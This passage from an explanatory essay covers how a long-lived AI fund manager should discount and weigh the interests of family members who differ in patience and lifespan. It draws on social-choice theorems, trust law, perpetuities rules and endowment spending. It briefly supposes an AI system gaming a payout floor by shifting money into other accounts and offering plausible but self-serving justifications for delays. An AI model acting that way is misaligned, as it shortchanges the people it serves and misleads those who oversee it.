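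A limit on how much people are morally required to give up protects present people most directly. Greaves describes a view on which people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. On that view, a generation can agree that saving two-thirds of its income would be best and still be entitled to save less. The system could let the grandmother decide how much of her own share to give up, and keep δ at zero when it compares the results. However, somebody would still have to decide where to set the limit.

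### Whose survival counts?

Some AI research bases discounting on the chance that the agent will stop running. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* observes that how long people are willing to run a system often depends on its results. It suggests giving later rewards exponentially less weight when the system's survival is uncertain in this way. This makes sense for a system that may stop running before it finishes a task.

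But a learning agent may become more confident of its survival the longer it survives. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies AIXI, the ideal learning agent defined in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The longer AIXI survives, the closer it comes to certainty that it will not die on its current path, although it may still believe that other actions would have killed it. A fund manager that discounted only for its own risk of dying would therefore become more patient each year, while the grandmother's chance of dying rose.

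In the fund, the grandmother's hazard rate matters far more than the system's. If the fund's arrangements have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting another year and she has a 95.9 per cent chance of surviving it, a payment delayed by a year has about a 95.8 per cent chance of reaching her. If the system were certain to last, this would rise only to 95.9 per cent.

*The philanthropist's paradox* describes a donor who will never die and wants to help only people who are alive in 2017. The donor's money doubles every fifty years, and 1 per cent of the original population dies each year, so these deaths are the only reason not to keep waiting. The essay suggests a binding commitment to spend the money in 2067. But if the donor sets aside an equal share for each person and a dead person's share is wasted, 2067 is no better than 2017, because the money will have doubled but half of it will be wasted.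 The best date would be around 2045, and the gain from waiting would be only about 6 per cent.

By 2067 many new people will have been born, and a donor who cares about everyone then alive will want to invest for longer. Without the commitment, the donor would delay payment again, and the original beneficiaries would die without being paid. The family fund could do the same each time a great-grandchild is born. To prevent this, the mandate could give the grandmother's share its own payment date, which later models could bring forward but not postpone.

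## How can one agent serve people who differ in patience and lifespan?

A payment date can protect one person's share, but many of the fund's decisions affect the whole family, and its members may disagree about how long to wait. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 a day, so he values a benefit tomorrow half as much as one today. Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, and they decide by adding their two valuations. Today's 10 units are worth 10 + 10 = 20 and tomorrow's 15 are worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5, so they take the 10.

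If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the couple would rather wait for the 15. When the day comes, they will change their minds, though neither of them would do so alone. The reversal happens because Constantine discounts the future more steeply. A unit ten days away is worth about 0.001 to him and 0.107 to Patience, so Patience practically decides their plans for the distant future, while they have an equal say over today.

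Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is general. When members of a group differ in patience, a smooth rule for choosing on their behalf must follow one member and ignore the rest if it is to respect unanimous preferences and rank options the same way however far off they are. Majority voting doesn't solve this, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In their laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the people choosing for groups with different discount factors favoured the present as the couple do, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

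Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that these experiments did not test whether anyone would abandon a plan. The subjects made one-off choices between fixed options, and nobody asked them again after the first benefit had arrived. The experiments therefore show only that people treat near and distant dates differently when they choose for a mixed group.

### Conditions that cannot all hold

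Pitis reaches a similar result for artificial agents, starting with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. For each plan, the agent adds the discounted total for work to the discounted total for play.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
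| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. If it replans every day, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis shows that adding up the objectives differently would not have avoided this, given three conditions that most designers would accept. The first is expected utility, which requires the agent and each principal to rank uncertain prospects by their average value, weighted by probability. This follows from four older axioms, which say roughly that preferences don't contradict each other, don't run in circles, don't reverse when the same extra possibility is mixed into both options, and don't treat any outcome as infinitely better than another.

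The second condition, time consistency, requires the agent's ranking today of what to do from tomorrow onwards to match the ranking it will have tomorrow. The third, Pareto indifference, requires the agent to find two options equally good if every principal does. Pitis chose this over the stronger rule that the agent must prefer whatever everyone prefers, so that a designer could count a sociopath's wishes negatively. Two further technical conditions are that the method must work whatever the principals prefer, and that each principal must make some difference to the result.

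A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that an agent that satisfies expected utility and Pareto indifference must maximise a weighted sum of its principals' values, with fixed weights. If the agent satisfies expected utility and time consistency, it must have a discount factor of its own. The proof shows that these two requirements conflict.

Suppose two plans would both start tomorrow. The impatient principal, whose discount factor is 0.5, finds them equally good. The patient principal, whose discount factor is 0.9, will find the first plan better by 10 units tomorrow, which is worth 9 units today. If the patient principal has a weight of one, the first plan is better by 9 units today in the weighted sum. The agent's own discount factor must then be 0.9 to turn tomorrow's 10 units into today's 9. But if the patient principal finds two plans equally good and the impatient one does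 not, the same reasoning requires the agent's discount factor to be 0.5, so no single discount factor works for both pairs of plans.

### Weights that drift

The proof assumes that each principal's weight is the same on both days. Pitis's way out is to multiply each weight by that principal's own discount factor at every step:

wᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ(t) × γᵢ.

Here wᵢ(t) is the weight of principal i at step t, and γᵢ is that principal's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 2.68 (0.25 + 2.43), and starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

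Engineers usually give an agent a Markovian reward, which depends only on the agent's present situation and action. Pitis's agent needs rewards that also depend on what happened before. To account for that history, the agent only has to store one extra number for each principal.

Millner and Heal had already derived the same weights for groups of people. As they explain, Jackson and Yariv's result assumes that a group must rank future options the same way no matter when it ranks them. A group whose members differ in patience can meet that requirement or keep to its plans, but not both. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) adds that Jackson and Yariv also assume a single stream of consumption that everyone shares, which removes another way to settle the conflict.

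The new weights have a large effect over a long period. Suppose the family fund has two principals who start with equal weights, but one discounts at 3 per cent a year and the other at 0.5 per cent. After t years, the patient principal's weight is exp(0.025t) times the other's, which is about 1.3 times after ten years, 3.5 times after fifty and 12 times after a century. If η is 1, the system should divide each year's spending in proportion to the weights. Out of $100,000, each principal would get $50,000 in the first year, but a century later the patient one would get about $92,000 and the other about $8,000. A foundation is much more likely than a person to be the patient principal and to still exist after a century.

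### Does a fair start justify the drift?

Millner and Heal defend the drift with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then returned and weighted the sisters equally again, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha.

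An agent with drifting weights provably makes the same choices as one that gives each sister a constant weight but counts her whole life since the inheritance, discounted at her own rate. Ada's weight is lower at 70 because the agent still counts the ten good years she has already had.

This is a good defence when the impatient person did receive the early benefits, but the formula lowers Ada's weight whether she received them or not. If lawyers had frozen the inheritance for ten years and neither sister had received anything, Ada's weight relative to Bertha's would still have fallen by 22 per cent at the rates of 3 and 0.5 per cent. Ada might have accepted this at 60, when she cared less about being 70, but at 70 she could reasonably object that she has received nothing so far and needs the money as much as her sister does.

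The defence also depends on the starting date. For the twins, the day they inherited is a natural choice, but the family fund could use several dates, including the day it was set up and the day each person joined. The mandate should record the current weights as well as the starting date, because a new model that reset the weights would redistribute money from the patient to the impatient.

### The hotel

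Bahmani and colleagues work through a case in which a compromise between two principals looks odd to both of them. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time, which costs each of them $1 million in the year of the work and then brings each of them $6 million a year. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. If they wait k years before expanding, the value to an owner with discount factor λ is

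(3 − 4λᵏ + 7λᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − λ).

| When they expand | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to. Their combined utility is highest if the agent waits two years. By then, further delay would benefit Bob less than it would harm Alice, because Bob cares very little about what happens after that.

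A manager must count the years to follow this plan, because the hotel is the same in the third year as in the first. If it recalculated after two years with equal weights, it would decide to wait another two, and the hotel would never expand. Pitis's weights avoid this problem. After two years, Alice's weight is (2/3)² and Bob's is (1/3)², a ratio of four to one, and with those weights expanding at once is the best choice. A manager without a memory could also choose at random. If it expands with a probability of one in four each year, the expected total is about $13.7 million, which is better than either simple policy but worse than counting the years.

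Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can get the largest total by choosing its actions based only on the current situation and the number of steps so far. After a certain number of steps, it can stop counting and follow a fixed rule that best suits the most patient principal, with the next most patient breaking any ties.

A computer can find the best strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the discount factors aren't too close together. If they are almost equal, the principals' disagreement takes a long time to fade. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the agent has to plan 762 steps ahead before it can settle on the fixed rule. Forbidding memory doesn't make the calculation easier. Even with only two principals who receive identical rewards, deciding whether any memoryless strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, which means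 no known method is fast in every case.

Adding up their valuations also gives Alice more influence from the start, because an endless income of $1 million a year is worth $3 million to her and only $1.5 million to Bob. Jackson and Yariv point out that economists can correct for this by multiplying each person's total by one minus their discount factor, so that a steady income counts the same for everyone. With that correction, the best time to expand the hotel is after three years. Neither calculation is more rational than the other, so a designer has to decide what equal weights should mean before the drift begins.

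A designer might prefer a single constant discount rate. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) shows how to choose it if the agent must respect unanimity only in choices between single rewards at different dates. Given an independence condition and time consistency, the agent's discount factor must be a geometric mean of the principals' factors, which is about 0.47 for Alice and Bob if they count equally. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require the planner to follow a preference only when every individual in every generation shares it. They prove that a planner with a constant rate can meet this requirement without ignoring anyone, and *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains that this works if the planner is more patient than all the individuals.

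The hotel's manager would make opposite choices under these two solutions. Expanding is worthwhile only for someone with a discount factor above 4/7, or about 0.57. The geometric mean is below that, so the hotel never expands, and the owners get $13.5 million by their own valuations. A planner more patient than Alice expands at once, and the owners get $13 million. Both solutions are consistent and easy to run, but they give up the gains from compromise.

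### Principals who disagree about the facts

Weights may also have to change because principals expect different things to happen. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between two people. Half a cake is worth 20 units to either of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 units. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so both prefer this to an even split.

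A robot with fixed equal weights would not honour the bet. If it saw that the cake was red, it would cut the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch and Russell prove that an agent must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, and multiply each principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to what the agent has since observed. Otherwise, some other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. When the cake is red, Alice's weight is therefore nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake.

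A bet like this can be useful for a short-lived person. Suppose the grandmother is confident that she will reach 95 and her granddaughter doubts it. Both might accept an arrangement that pays the grandmother more if she lives to 95 and leaves the granddaughter more if she doesn't. An annuity does much the same thing, and it pays the grandmother when she needs the money.

But the rule applies to every disagreement, even ones about the stock market or the weather. If the grandmother gave a 10 per cent chance to each of three independent events that her granddaughter thought 90 per cent likely, and all three happened, the granddaughter's weight would be 729 times hers. Overconfidence is a poor reason for someone to lose almost all her influence over her own care. Pitis suggests using one set of probabilities for everyone, perhaps the agent's, because such bargains waste value when the agent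 knows more than its principals. That seems right for a family, but Critch and Russell were thinking partly of rival nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and a rival might not join unless it could bet on its own beliefs.

### When principals die and others take their place

Alice and Bob own their hotel forever, but a long-lived agent will usually have to act for its first principals' successors. If it is perfectly time-consistent, it will keep following the plan set by its first principals' preferences, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. Because of the drift, that plan will in the long run follow the preferences of only the most patient of them. A fund set up in 2026 could still be following one person's preferences in 2126, decades after that person died.

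Giving later generations some weight from the start helps less than one might hope. If the generations never end, their weights must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. With weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the first ten generations have 99.9 per cent of the total. Pitis points out that if there is a limit to how well or badly any generation can fare, a finite number of early generations will decide the outcome, which is hardly better than letting the first generation decide alone.

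Concern for one's descendants may not protect them either. *Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) models a society in which parents care about their children and people's tastes vary in ways that nobody else can observe. If the planner counts only the first generation's welfare, including its concern for its descendants, the efficient plan lets inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. To avoid this, Farhi and Werning also study plans that value later generations directly.

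Millner and Heal, who defended the drift for the twins, are more cautious when the group's members change. They imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens think later generations should count for much less, and others disagree. An ethical planner could ignore these opinions and, like Calvo and Obstfeld's planner, apply people's own impatience only within their lifetimes. It would decide for itself how much each generation counts, so it could keep to its plans. Millner and Heal expect that in practice each living generation will instead vote according to its own opinions, and its successors will then revise the plan.

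Pitis argues that a long-lived agent should give up some consistency, because the living should not be bound by their ancestors' preferences. One option is to ignore the date and choose the fixed rule that does best on average over time. For the agent with work and play, this rule is to work forever, which has a value of 3.00. But playing once at the start would raise the first day's value to 3.20 without making any later day worse. Another option is to reset the weights every N steps, but the agent would then play again after each reset.

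Pitis prefers what the paper calls historical discounting, in which the influence of past principals fades gradually. At each step, the agent updates a principal's weight y by the rule

new y = η × y × (γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × w.

In this formula, γᵢ is the principal's discount factor, γ is the agent's own, and w is the starting weight that the present generation would give. η, which is unrelated to the η in the Ramsey formula, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the past the agent keeps. At η = 1 the founders stay in control, and at η = 0 each generation starts afresh.

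Pitis tests the rule on a version of the work-and-play agent whose tastes change during the first ten steps. At first, the agent enjoys play every day and discounts future play steeply. By the tenth step, it enjoys play only if it hasn't played in the previous nine steps, and it discounts play at the same rate as work.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
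| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At an η of 0.98, the first decision-maker gets 99.9 per cent of what full control would bring, and later ones still get their way after about fifty steps. The first decision-maker loses so little because, with a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit fifty steps ahead keeps only half a per cent of its value. A founder who discounted at 0.5 per cent a year would still value a benefit fifty years ahead at 78 per cent of its full value, and would lose much more by handing over control.

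Historical discounting can also limit the drift. Suppose the fund updates its weights once a year with an η of 0.98. Each new generation has one principal who discounts at 3 per cent and one who discounts at 0.5 per cent, and both start with a weight of one. If the agent uses the patient principal's discount factor, that principal's weight stays at one and the other's settles at about 0.45. The ratio of the patient principal's weight to the other's therefore levels off at 2.2 instead of passing 12.

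But if the agent uses the impatient principal's discount factor, the patient one's weight reaches about 4.2 after a century and keeps growing. Pitis's theorem doesn't determine which discount factor the agent should use, and the paper leaves this open as an ethical question. A designer who built the rule into an agent's training without considering this question could wrongly believe that the rule had stopped the drift.

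Agents can also discount their records of who has received what. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) describe a case where Alice has received benefits alone for ten steps when Bob joins. If there is one unit to give at each step, an agent that remembers everything and tries to equalise their totals gives Bob every unit for the next ten steps. If the agent instead multiplies its record of past benefits by 0.9 at each step, Alice's ten units count as about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he catches up after about five steps. Kumar and Yeoh's main reason for discounting is practical, since an undiscounted record grows without limit and their learning agents failed to find fair policies over long periods.

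In the family fund, this would stop a newborn great-grandchild from claiming everything until the child's total matched what the grandmother had received over many years. However, if the agent had underpaid the grandmother for ten years, its record of that debt would also shrink each year, and she might die before collecting what was left.

### Impatience and short lives

Jackson and Yariv give unequal life expectancy as one reason spouses differ in patience. They cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect, on average, to live about 50 per cent longer than he will, and they infer that the two discount the value of savings at substantially different rates. The inference makes sense for savings that each spouse will spend in old age, but it doesn't follow that the husband is impatient about their children's inheritance.

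An agent with drifting weights would wrongly reduce a person's influence if it treated her short life as impatience. Of every 100 women aged 80, 47 live to 90, so a benefit due at 90 is worth about 47 per cent as much to the grandmother today as it would be if she were certain to survive. If the agent included this risk of death in her discount factor and multiplied her weight by that factor each year, her weight would fall to 47 per cent of its starting value by the time she was 90. If she were still alive then, she would have lost more than half her influence because of a risk she had already survived.

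The system can avoid this by tracking whether she is alive. It then accounts for her chance of survival when estimating what a later payment will do for her, and she keeps her full weight for as long as she lives. This also removes some of the conflict that Pitis identified, because the theorem applies only when principals have different discount factors. If the family members differ only in how long they are likely to live, they can all have the same discount factor, and nobody's weight needs to change over time.

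The grandmother may want home care soon but be perfectly patient about her family's future. Pitis's method combines objectives rather than whole people, so the system could record her comfort and her hopes for the family as two objectives with separate discount factors. But if the system already counts her great-grandchildren's education for their sake, adding her wish for it would count the same benefit twice. Millner and Heal's ethical planner would ignore her views on how much later generations should count, though Millner and Heal note that this is paternalistic if people take pleasure in expecting their descendants to do well.

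Her death also affects her two objectives differently. The fund can no longer make her more comfortable, so that objective ends without anyone changing its weight. Her hopes for the family can still be fulfilled or disappointed, so the mandate has to state how long they should continue to count, within any legal limits on honoring the wishes of the dead.

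## How do trusts and endowments divide benefits between the living and their successors?

Lawyers have long dealt with managers that outlast the people they serve, mostly through the trust. A trustee holds and manages property for other people, on terms set by the person who gave it. In the standard example, also used in CALI's online casebook chapter *Duty of Impartiality*, a daughter benefits from the property for life and the grandchildren then receive what remains. The trustee can be a bank, which has no natural lifespan, so its position is the closest legal match to that of the AI system in the family fund.

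Trustees owe all these beneficiaries a duty of impartiality. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 803* requires them to give "due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests" when they invest, manage and distribute the property. The shares need not be equal, because the founder may have given people unequal interests. The official comment on Colorado's statute, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-106* (1995), derives the duty from loyalty, because a trustee who owes loyalty to several people must respect the interests of all of them. A beneficiary's age does not weaken the duty. An old woman with a right to income for life will probably collect fewer payments than a young one, but the trustee can't treat any of those payments as less important.

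### Bonds, shares and a fixed percentage

Suppose the $2 million family fund is a trust that pays all its income to the grandmother for life and then passes to her granddaughter, and that the grandmother lives ten more years. The trustee could buy bonds that pay 5 per cent a year but never grow in value, or shares that pay 1.5 per cent in dividends and rise by 5.5 per cent a year.

| Plan | Paid to grandmother over ten years | Left for granddaughter |
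|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Shares, paying out dividends only | $386,000 | $3,416,000 |
| Shares, paying out 4 per cent of the fund each year | $917,000 | $2,688,000 |

If the trustee chooses shares and pays out only the dividends, the grandmother loses $614,000 and her granddaughter gains $1.4 million. Greenleaf Trust's *Fiduciary's Power to Adjust Update* (2025) warns that a trustee who reasonably thinks such a portfolio prudent might still breach the duty of impartiality. Bonds favour the grandmother instead. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the $2 million left for the granddaughter will buy only what $1.64 million buys today.

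American law now lets trustees choose investments separately from deciding how to divide the proceeds. A trustee with a power to adjust can invest for the best overall return and then move some of the growth to the person who lives on the income. The law firm Drummond Woodsum (2002) explained in a seminar paper that interest rates and dividends had fallen so low that a diversified portfolio was certain to disappoint that person.

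A trustee can also convert the trust into a unitrust, which pays out a fixed percentage of its value each year, regardless of how much of the return comes from dividends. The ACTEC Foundation's *The New Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* reports that federal tax rules accept a rate of 3 to 5 per cent and that about two-thirds of states have passed unitrust statutes. Both women then benefit when the fund grows, so they have less reason to disagree about investments. They can still disagree about the percentage, because raising it from 3 to 5 would give the grandmother about $375,000 more over the ten years and leave her granddaughter about $520,000 less.

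An AI system told to maximise the fund's growth would choose the shares. If it paid out only dividends, it would shift most of the benefit to the granddaughter without using a discount rate, so its designer should set the payout separately. The comparison with a trustee is limited, though, because a fixed percentage takes no account of a year in which the grandmother's care costs more than usual. A trustee with discretion can respond to that, and a court can order one who doesn't to explain why. If the mandate is only to "serve the family", the grandmother's interest isn't defined precisely enough for an AI system to be impartial about it.

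### How long can the dead decide?

In medieval England, landowners tried to keep estates in their families forever. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, recounts that from 1285 an owner could require land to pass down the family line indefinitely. Heirs escaped the restriction through sham lawsuits, lawyers invented new restrictions, and judges struck many of those down. The rule against perpetuities grew out of this contest, beginning with the Duke of Norfolk's Case in 1682. Under the traditional rule, a gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that, within 21 years of the death of someone then alive, it will either belong to a definite person or fail.

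Suppose the grandmother leaves property in trust for her granddaughter for life, and then for the granddaughter's children when they reach 21. The children's gift is valid because every child will reach 21 within 21 years of the granddaughter's death. If the children had to wait until 30, the traditional rule would make their gift void. The granddaughter could have a baby next year and then die, along with everyone else now alive, and the child would turn 30 more than 21 years after those deaths.

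The rule against perpetuities let a founder provide for people she knew and see their children through to adulthood, but do little beyond that. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) describes the rule as the chief limit, for more than two centuries, on a giver's power to tie up property. According to an estimate on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the rule kept trusts to roughly 100 years.

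The rule was hard to apply. Courts assumed, for instance, that a woman over 70 might still have a child, and struck out gifts on that basis. Many states replaced this test with a "wait and see" approach, under which a gift fails only if it does not take effect in time. Others abolished the rule or extended the limit by centuries, largely for tax and business reasons. A federal tax change in 1986 let families shelter a limited sum from estate taxes for as long as a trust lasted, and states then competed to attract these trusts.

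Dukeminier and Krier counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had abolished the rule against perpetuities for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. By November 2025, according to Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* (2025), more than 30 states besides Minnesota allowed trusts to last more than 90 years, and fewer than five kept the original rule. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created from August 2025. The limit for new trusts is 300 years in Texas, 360 in Indiana and 1,000 in West Virginia (West Virginia Code), while South Dakota has none. New York still measures the period by human lives. Against this trend, a bill before the Hawaii Legislature (2026) proposed a 50-year limit on certain trusts that benefit their founders' own families.

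The repeals are weak evidence that very long horizons are good for beneficiaries, since states had their own reasons to attract trust business. In a long trust, future beneficiaries can greatly outnumber the living. If everyone in a family had two children and generations were 30 years apart, a founder would have about 65,000 descendants in the sixteenth generation alone, and a 500-year trust would last long enough to include them.

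For an AI system, the useful idea is to tie the horizon to the lives of people who exist when someone writes the mandate, rather than to the life of the system. This measure would fail if one of those lives belonged to a digital mind that never died. FindLaw's *Rule against perpetuities* reproduces a New York clause against a related trick, which forbids founders to name so many people that it becomes unreasonably difficult to prove when the last has died. The rule against perpetuities also depends on judges, who can void a gift even if the trustee would happily administer it forever. An AI system's mandate has no such limit unless somebody writes one in or the fund is legally a trust.

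### Guarding the future against the present

The traditional rule did not limit how long a charity could last, so the family's foundation could go on indefinitely under either the old law or the new. Its trustees would have to decide how much to spend each year. The economist James Tobin gave the classic answer in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974). He called the trustees of an endowed university "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". Because they assume the university is immortal and have no pure time preference, they should spend only what the endowment can support for ever.

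The rate follows from the real return, meaning the return after inflation. If an endowment earns i per cent and prices rise by π per cent, it must grow by π per cent to buy as much next year as this year. That leaves

s = i − π

to spend. With a return of 7 per cent and inflation of 2 per cent, a $2 million endowment can spend 5 per cent, or $100,000, in the first year and raise its spending in line with prices.

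Uneven returns lower the rate at which an endowment can sustain its spending. If it gains 27 per cent one year and loses 13 per cent the next, its average return is 7 per cent, but it grows by only about 5.1 per cent a year because the loss applies to a larger sum. It can then spend only about 3 per cent a year.

Tobin's trustees pay out $100,000 from their $2 million in the first year because they want every generation to get the same amount. The patient planner in Arrow's argument about saving would pay out only about $33,000 from the same fund, so the living do much better under the trustees. In the Ramsey formula, level spending means that growth (g) is zero, so δ must equal the whole 5 per cent return unless η is infinite. A designer who copied an endowment's spending rule would therefore make the same payments as a rather impatient planner, even though the trustees reject impatience.

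The legal scholar Henry Hansmann objected in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990) that later generations will probably be richer, so fairness gives a university little reason to save for them. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be about 2.7 times as rich in 50 years. If the good done by extra money is inversely proportional to income (an η of 1), a payment with the same buying power will then do 37 per cent as much good as it does today. The objection is strong where growth is likely and the beneficiaries share in it, but weaker for an endowment that helps people whose incomes don't grow or that may be needed in a disaster.

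Equal spending each year also suits a university better than a family. A university admits new students every year, so each group gets a similar benefit. In the family fund, ten equal yearly payments to the grandmother and sixty to her granddaughter would give the granddaughter six times as much in total. An AI system that used Tobin's rule would still need another rule for dividing each year's money.

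US tax law deals with the opposite danger, that a foundation will postpone spending for ever. Since 1969 it has required private foundations to pay out a minimum amount, and the basic requirement is now about 5 per cent of the value of their investments each year. A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, and a further tax if it still doesn't pay out the money. With $2 million invested, the family's foundation would have to pay out about $100,000 a year, even if its managers expected the money to do much more good later.

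A payout floor would be easy to give an AI system and to check, and the family could adopt one without first settling the argument about discounting. But a floor still allows some delay. A foundation can count reasonable administrative costs towards its floor, and generally also gifts to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no payout deadline of its own. An AI system could likewise meet its target by moving money to another account. It could also send every payment to the granddaughter, so the grandmother would need her own floor or payment date.

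### Purposes that wear out

The French economist Turgot attacked perpetual foundations in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders can't foresee what later generations will need and can't pass on their enthusiasm to the people who will run the foundation, so even a useful foundation may end up serving its own administrators. He also argued that because people keep creating new foundations, ones that never ended would eventually absorb all private property. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived still had a tombstone, the living would have to knock the tombstones down to find land to farm.

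John Stuart Mill made a similar case in an 1833 essay on corporation and church property. He thought it absurd that what someone wanted on a single day should bind people for centuries, when that person might have changed their mind by the next morning. In his view, the state should respect a founder's wishes for about as far ahead as people can foresee, and could then put the money to better use. But he held that anyone already living on the income should keep it for life or receive compensation. An AI system that revised the family fund's purpose could likewise keep paying for the grandmother's care and change only what happened afterwards.

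Courts can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible or impractical, under a doctrine called cy pres, from the Law French for "as near as". In 1867 a Massachusetts court applied it to a bequest for the campaign against slavery, which the country had since abolished, and much of the money went to educating freed people. A related doctrine lets trustees depart from instructions when circumstances change in ways the founder did not anticipate. As Cronan describes, a New York court used it in 1931 to release the trustees of the publisher Joseph Pulitzer's estate from terms that tied them to a failing newspaper.

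An AI system should notice when its instructions no longer serve their purpose, but rewriting them alone would be dangerous. Pulitzer's trustees had to persuade a judge who had no stake in the outcome. If the fund is legally a trust, its human or corporate trustee can also ask a judge to approve a change. Otherwise, the mandate has to name somebody who can approve it.

In a codicil to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5 per cent to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which he expected each fund to hold about £4.06 million. Franklin died in 1790, so the second century ended in 1990.

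By then Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The target was about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's day, so Boston reached a quarter of it and Philadelphia about a ninth. The first century's payout still helped found a technical college in Boston, and Philadelphia put part of the final sum into scholarships for people learning trades.

Franklin's plan avoided endless postponement because it set two fixed dates for spending and offered loans in the meantime. The loans failed because factories replaced apprenticeships, and few people qualified or wanted to borrow, so the managers had to invest the idle money elsewhere. An AI system that applied the original conditions literally would have turned away nearly everyone alive and let the money accumulate for later generations. A mandate could guard against this by requiring a review whenever the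 number of eligible people falls sharply.

### Agents, trustees and machines

Much recent legal writing on AI starts from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies an agent's main duties to AI systems: to interpret instructions reasonably, stay within its authority, disclose important facts and act loyally. Disclosure would be particularly useful to the grandmother. She should hear, without having to ask, that the shares pay her much less than bonds would, or that she might not live to receive a delayed payment.

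Agency law is a poor guide to what a long-lived agent owes to successors. An agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies, whereas a trustee's continues. Agents also owe undivided loyalty to one principal unless everyone concerned consents to their serving others, and the unborn can't consent. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that AI systems can't give such loyalty because the companies that train, host and adapt them all impose rules, and developers' instructions override those of users.

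Trust law shows that a trustee can be loyal to several people. But a trustee divides that loyalty among beneficiaries, while an AI system also follows the instructions of companies with their own interests. A company that charges a percentage of the fund each year earns more the longer the money stays there. Corporate trustees face the same temptation because, as Cronan notes, they lose fees when trusts break up. Kolt discusses a proposal to presume an AI agent disloyal unless it could show how its actions served the user. Under this rule, each model would have to justify every delay in paying the grandmother. Language models can easily produce plausible justifications, though, so somebody would have to check them against the payments she had received.

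Trustees who neglect a beneficiary can lose their money, reputation and position. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that liability can't deter a model in the same way, because the model owns nothing. The paper concludes that the company providing the service would have to be the legal agent and take full responsibility, but notes that companies often use terms of service to limit what users can recover. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will be enough for systems that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale.

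A court can also remove a trustee and appoint an independent one. A company that replaces one of its models under the same mandate is more like a bank assigning a new clerk to an account. If the grandmother's complaint is about the mandate or the company's fees, she needs the right to move her share elsewhere, or an independent person who can decide quickly. If a lawsuit took three years, she would have more than a one-in-ten chance of dying before it ended. Her estate might still win damages, but too late to pay for her care.

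## How do corporations, which need not die, treat people who do?

The company that runs an AI system can outlast anyone who sues it, because a corporation has no natural lifespan. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, gives its corporations perpetual existence unless their founders choose otherwise. American judges have had about two centuries to work out what corporations owe their mortal shareholders, workers and customers.

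### What immortality is for

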